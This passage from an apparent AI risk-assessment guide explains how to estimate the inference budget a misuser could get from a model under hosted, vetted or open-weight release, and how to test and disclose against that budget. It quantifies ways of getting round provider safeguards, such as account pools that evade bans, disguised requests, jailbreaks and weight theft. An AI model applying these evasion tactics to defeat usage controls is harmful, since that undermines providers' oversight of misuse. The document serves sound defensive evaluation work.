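Choosing the actor takes the most judgement. CSIS compares the path to a harm to a ladder, where every actor already has some rungs and AI supplies some of the missing ones. A state weapons programme may already have most of the rungs, so a model could change its prospects less than a novice's, even though the state can buy far more tokens. An assessor should look for actors who lack capabilities the model could supply, and may need to consider several combinations of actor and pathway.

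If the assessor is unsure how much money or time the actor has, they can use a range. Zhang divides both into tiers. The novice's $30,000 falls between $1,000 and $50,000, and the 14 days fall between a week and a month. The money tiers draw on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost $50,000 or less. At the $1.33 per million tokens assumed for rented hardware, $1,000 buys 750 million tokens and $50,000 buys 37.5 billion.

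### The running case compared

The table shows both limits for each route. For the hosted rows, we assume that tokens cost $0.20 per million and that each account is limited to 1 million tokens a minute. Where the provider bans accounts promptly, each one yields 5 million usable tokens, and a replacement costs $50 and takes a day to get. For the last column, we assume that each run of 50 million tokens has an independent 1 per cent chance of success.

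| Route | Tokens the money buys | Tokens the time allows | Assumed budget | Full runs | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted account, never banned | 150 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 400 | 98% |
| One account at a time, prompt bans | 2.9 billion | 70 million | 70 million | 1 | 1% |
| Pool of 100 accounts, prompt bans | 2.9 billion | 7 billion | 2.9 billion | 58 | 44% |
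| Open weights on four rented servers | 22.5 billion | 24 billion | 22.5 billion | 450 | 99% |

Price accounts for little of the difference between the hosted and open token budgets here. The novice pays more than six times as much per token on a rented server as through a hosted account, yet gets almost the same number of tokens from open weights as from an account that is never banned. Banning accounts promptly cuts the hosted total from 20 billion tokens to 70 million, nearly 300-fold. To hold the novice to 70 million tokens by price alone, the provider would have to charge about $430 per million, more than 2,000 times the assumed price, and ordinary customers would leave.

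Spending caps limit the novice's token use more than price does, but less than quick account bans do. The $250 monthly cap on Google's first paid tier would limit the novice to 1.25 billion tokens, 18 times as many as quick bans allow. On an account with a high rate limit and no effective cap, the novice could use 150 billion tokens, far more than the same money buys on rented servers. If the provider doesn't enforce its rules, hosting a model may give this novice more tokens than publishing it would.

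For vetted access, the assessor should set a budget of zero for a novice who stays outside the approved organisations and a separate, possibly large budget for one who gets hold of an approved account. The assessor should state the chance of getting an account separately from the budget.

### How fragile the lowest figure is

A developer who argues that a hosted model is safe because misusers get few tokens is relying on the 70 million figure, which is the least certain in the table. This figure depends on the usable tokens per account (*V*), the delay in replacing an account (*d*), and the cost of the replacement (*c*). The next table varies *V* and *d* together for a novice with one account at a time. It keeps *c* at $50 and allows for the time it takes to use up each account's tokens.

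| Usable tokens per account | One-hour delay | One-day delay | One-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 170 million | 7 million | 1 million |
| 5 million | 1.6 billion | 70 million | 10 million |
| 50 million | 9 billion | 700 million | 100 million |
| 500 million | 18 billion | 5 billion | 1 billion |

Only three of the 12 combinations keep the novice below the 30 million tokens that models needed to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. With a one-hour delay and 500 million tokens per account, the novice gets almost as many tokens as someone the provider never bans.

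The cost of an account makes no difference anywhere in this table, because the novice runs out of time before money. It matters when accounts can be replaced quickly. With a one-hour replacement delay and 5 million tokens per account, the novice would have time to use about 310 accounts in 14 days, but could afford that many only if each cost less than about $95. At $200 each, the total would fall from 1.6 billion tokens to about 750 million.

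These uncertainties call for a margin, but choosing the worst plausible value for every input at once can make it too large. When time is the limit, the total is roughly *V* × *t* / *d*. Suppose *V* and *d* could each be wrong by a factor *f*, and the two errors are independent. Errors that multiply become errors that add when expressed as logarithms, and independent errors partly cancel, so a combined error of similar likelihood is

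*f*<sup>√2</sup>, rather than *f*<sup>2</sup>.

If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the margin is a factor of about 26 instead of 100, which raises the 70 million tokens to about 1.8 billion instead of 7 billion. The smaller factor isn't valid if the same circumstance would make both estimates wrong. For example, a reseller that hides its customers well may also replace their accounts within minutes. In that case, the assessor should use the factor of 100.

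Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. Measuring *V* and *d* with a red team is therefore better than widening the margin, because the measurements could show that the true total is either lower or higher than assumed.

### A criminal group and a state

The same calculation applies to the other two actors described earlier, a criminal group with $1 million and six months and a state programme with $100 million and two years. Both have time to build a payment record, so their rate limit in the top row is 40 million tokens a minute, assuming the provider approves the spending. The pools have 100 accounts each for the novice and the group, and 2,700 for the state. Alibaba ran more than 3,500 accounts at its peak, so a pool of 2,700 is realistic.

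| Route | Novice | Criminal group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted account, never banned | 20 billion | 5 trillion | 42 trillion |
| One account at a time, prompt bans | 70 million | 910 million | 3.7 billion |
| Pool of accounts, prompt bans | 2.9 billion | 91 billion | 9.8 trillion |
| Open weights on rented servers | 22.5 billion | 750 billion | 75 trillion |

The group and the state have little reason to use one account at a time, so the pool row applies to them under hosted access with bans. For an actor with a large pool of accounts, bans work much like a surcharge, here $10 per million tokens. All three actors get about eight times as many tokens from open weights as from a pool.

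Even that difference depends on the actor's skill. If a criminal group could disguise its requests well enough to get 50 million usable tokens from each account, the surcharge would fall to $1 per million tokens, and the total price of hosted tokens to $1.20 per million. That is slightly less than the $1.33 on rented servers, so publishing the weights would no longer give the group a larger budget. Publishing them would still give the group a model it could retrain and that nobody could withdraw.

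Once a budget reaches trillions of tokens, its exact size is no longer informative. The assessor should instead ask whether the model could do the task with any number of tokens, and whether an obstacle such as vetting would block the actor's access entirely.

### Testing at the assumed budget

A budget of 22.5 billion tokens covers many attempts. If the total is *T* and each attempt uses *b* tokens, the misuser can make *k* = *T* / *b* attempts. If the evaluator estimates that one attempt of that length succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

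Showing that the misuser would probably fail takes more runs than the misuser has. If *m* test runs all fail, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below about 3 / *m*. For the misuser's overall chance to be under 10 per cent, *p* must be below about 0.105 / *k*. Together these give

*m* ≈ 28 × *k*.

At AISI's average of $10 a run, ruling out a 10 per cent chance that a novice succeeds at one task would cost about $280 if the novice has one attempt, $16,500 if they have 58 and $128,000 if they have 450. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that none of the test runs succeeds. A few early successes would show that the model is dangerous, and testing would then cost much less.

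When the full test costs too much, evaluators can extrapolate. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. If each try took 50 million tokens, each challenge would take about 18 billion. The novice could get that many from open weights or from an account that the provider never bans, but not from the pool.

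Depending on the attack pathway, a misuser may have to stop before the tokens run out. Wallace and colleagues thought that hundreds of attempts might be feasible for well-resourced actors who search open-source code for flaws on their own machines, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. For an attack on a live system, an assessor could therefore assume fewer attempts than the budget allows, and should give the reason.

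AISI is developing ways to forecast performance at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. It is also working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. If it doesn't, it matters little that each test attempt was shorter than the assumed budget allows. Otherwise, the report should describe the measured result as a lower bound and give both the tested and the assumed budget.

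### When to reopen the estimate

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or agent abilities, or in how they release it. An inference budget can also go out of date when the model stays the same, for example, if a provider raises a cap or relaxes an identity check, someone publishes a jailbreak, or account sellers cut their prices.

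A threefold change in the budget is a reasonable threshold for a new assessment, because success tends to rise only with the logarithm of the budget. For the novice with one account at a time, the assessor would redo the estimate if accounts began to yield 15 million usable tokens, or if the replacement delay fell to eight hours.

A given budget also achieves more with a more efficient model. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more token-efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity work. If a new model needs half as many tokens for the same job, 70 million tokens can do what took 140 million before, so reusing the old model's result would understate the risk.

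A developer that publishes weights has to anticipate these events, because it can't respond by restricting access. Tse and colleagues note that if a developer decides after release that an open model's risk is unacceptable, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. An assessor should therefore choose the period the estimate must cover, such as three years, and use the largest budget expected within it.

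### Two approaches to testing

Evaluators disagree about whether the release mode should affect the test. Some take a common-budget approach, testing every model without safeguards at the budget that open weights would allow, then separately estimating how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Others take a deployment-budget approach, testing each model with the safeguards its planned release would include and at the budget that release would allow.

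Clymer and colleagues' method resembles the common-budget approach, since it starts with a model that answers every request and measures the safeguards afterwards. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 (the report published with the model), Anthropic also assesses the model without safeguards, and concludes that it could significantly help well-resourced actors with chemical and biological weapons. The company still judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

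Tse and colleagues are closer to the deployment-budget approach. They would assess a hosted model as the provider intends to run it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but an open model by the most a well-resourced actor could get out of it after further training. OpenAI's policy, as Zhang quotes it, matches the effort in its tests to "the level of expected access". The EU Code partly supports both approaches. Under the Code, developers should match the abilities of misusers and, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, also the model's expected context of use.

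One argument for assuming the same budget for every release mode is that someone may steal a hosted model's weights. A thief would be as free of the provider's limits as someone who downloads a published model, so a test at the hosted budget would not cover theft. Developers spend money to prevent theft. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI isolated its internal systems more strictly and encrypted its checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

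How much weight theft matters depends on the actor. According to Zhang's survey, Google DeepMind argues in its policy that the people a model would help most with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to be as capable of stealing weights as a cybercrime syndicate. That seems right for a lone novice, but a syndicate could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and every novice who obtained a copy would then have the open-weight budget.

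A common budget also keeps test results useful when the release mode changes. Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then widened access and offered it through an API, and finally published the weights. A developer that tested only at the budget for vetted access would have needed new tests at both later stages. A common budget also helps when a company releases a model in two forms, as Anthropic did in September 2026 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. One test without safeguards can cover both forms, so only the safeguards need separate assessment.

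The main argument for a deployment budget is cost. AISI's study of token use included 78 cyber tasks. If ruling out success at the novice's open-weight budget takes $128,000 per task, testing a set of tasks the same size would cost about $10 million. Testing at a criminal group's budget would cost far more. Much of this money would be spent imitating misusers who could not exist under the planned release, while the same sum could pay for a thorough test of the bans.

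Testing the model as deployed can also reveal effects that a separate discount would miss. An agent that loses its account every 5 million tokens needs at least ten accounts to finish a run of 50 million, and may lose its place at each switch. An evaluator can simulate these interruptions by stopping the agent after every 5 million tokens and letting it continue from its own notes. If the success rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent, bans make each attempt less likely to succeed as well as reducing the number of attempts.

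A deployment budget makes the test depend on the least certain estimate. If the evaluator runs the model at 70 million tokens and an account turns out to yield ten times as many usable tokens as assumed, the result no longer applies and the evaluator has to repeat the test. With a common budget, the evaluator would only have to correct the estimate of the safeguards.

Evaluators can avoid much of the disagreement by measuring performance across a range of budgets instead of reporting a single score. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026), Noam Brown proposed evaluating models with curves of performance against compute and updating safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. An evaluator can run the model without safeguards up to the largest budget they can afford, then read its performance off the curve at the hosted and open-weight budgets.

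If both readings are acceptably low, the developer does not need to prove much about its bans. If only the hosted reading is low, the safety of the release depends on enforcement, and the developer should focus on measuring *V* and *d*. A decision to publish the weights should be based on the open-weight reading, because the developer can't reverse the release if the estimate proves wrong. This combination has the main benefits of a common budget and costs less, as long as the evaluator reports where the curve ends and separately tests how interruptions affect long runs.

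### Common errors

One error is to use the evaluator's own cap as the misuser's budget. A report that makes this error justifies its token limit by cost or convenience and does not mention a misuser. AISI explains that caps keep tests affordable and comparable but rest on the assumption that more tokens would change little, and that recent models can make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. *Beyond Success Rate* capped the cost of each run to control total spending, stopped any agent that exceeded the cap, and counted the run as a failure. This is a fair way to compare agents, but the cap does not represent any misuser's budget.

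If an assessor assumes that the misuser has only one account, the budget ends at the first ban or at one tier's spending cap. In the running case, the first ban comes after 5 million tokens, while a pool of accounts would supply 2.9 billion. An assessor may have good reason to think that a particular actor can't replace accounts, but the report should give that reason.

Counting safeguards twice makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose an assessor reduces the budget to allow for refusals, tests a version of the model that still refuses, and then discounts the result for refusals again. If refusals halve the success rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the extra discount wrongly lowers it to 1.25 per cent. Assessors can spot this error by checking whether the same safeguard appears at more than one stage of the calculation. Clymer and colleagues avoid it by counting the cost of bans only once,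 from a separate test.

The mistake of ignoring how long weights last is harder to notice, because the arithmetic may be correct on the day of release. The sign is an open-weight budget that uses current hardware prices and doesn't say how long it is valid. Özcan and colleagues point out that people can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely. The 14 days of the running case could therefore begin several years after release, when inference may be much cheaper.

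Confusing output tokens with total tokens can make the assumed budget too low or too high. Using Claude Fable 5.2's output price for the example agent, which mostly reads cached input, understates the novice's token budget about seventyfold. Conversely, an evaluator who allows 50 million output tokens gives that agent about 10 billion tokens in total. A report probably contains this error if its average price per token is close to the listed output price, or if it gives token counts without saying whether they include cached input.

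### What a report should disclose

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation and disagree with one input at a time. For each release mode, the report should therefore give:

- the actor's money, time and skill, and the pathway to harm;
- the price, rate limit and spending cap, or the hardware cost and speed;
- the values of *V*, *c* and *d*, and whether each is a measurement or an assumption;
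- the limit from money, the limit from time and the margin;
- the number and length of test attempts, whether the token counts include cached input, and which safeguards were on;
- any shortfall between the tested budget and the assumed one;
- the date of the estimate and the events that would reopen it.

Costs should be reported in the same detail, so that readers know which ones the total covers. *Beyond Success Rate* reports the cost of tokens separately from that of the paid services its agents used, such as web searches at half a cent each. It also lists the costs it leaves out, including infrastructure and analysts' time, some of which a misuser would also have to pay.

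In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the methods that eight developers reported using to bring out their models' full abilities. OpenAI reported 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 in its cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its own. The institute marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud "Not Mentioned". A reported number of attempts is hard to interpret without specifying a misuser to compare it with. Zhang asks, for example, whether five attempts or 100 better reflect the time and money an actor has.

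Few developers' policies contain the figures needed to set an assumed budget. Among the 12 that Zhang surveyed, the policy from Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, is unusually specific: it describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on compute. An assessor could use those figures directly. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, but the definition doesn't state how many tokens the model may use. Two evaluators with different budgets could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

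Zhang recommends fixing the assumptions about the actor before testing, just as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. This prevents a developer from seeing the results and then choosing an actor whose budget is too small to be dangerous. Zhang also notes that major open-weight developers such as MiniMax and DeepSeek have largely not published descriptions of the actors they worry about, although these developers have the least control after release.

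The disclosure can be short. For a hypothetical test of the novice's hosted access, it might read:

> For public hosted access, we consider one novice with $30,000 and 14 days, attacking a copy of a program offline. We assume a budget of 2.9 billion total tokens, including cached input, from a pool of 100 accounts, with money as the limit. This assumes that each account yields 5 million usable tokens, costs $50 and takes one day to replace. We have not measured any of these figures and have added no margin. We tested 100 runs of 50 million tokens each, with refusals removed and no bans, and none succeeded. The novice could make 58 such runs, so this result does not rule out an overall chance of success as high as 80 per cent. We will reassess if accounts yield more than 15 million usable tokens, and before any release of the weights.
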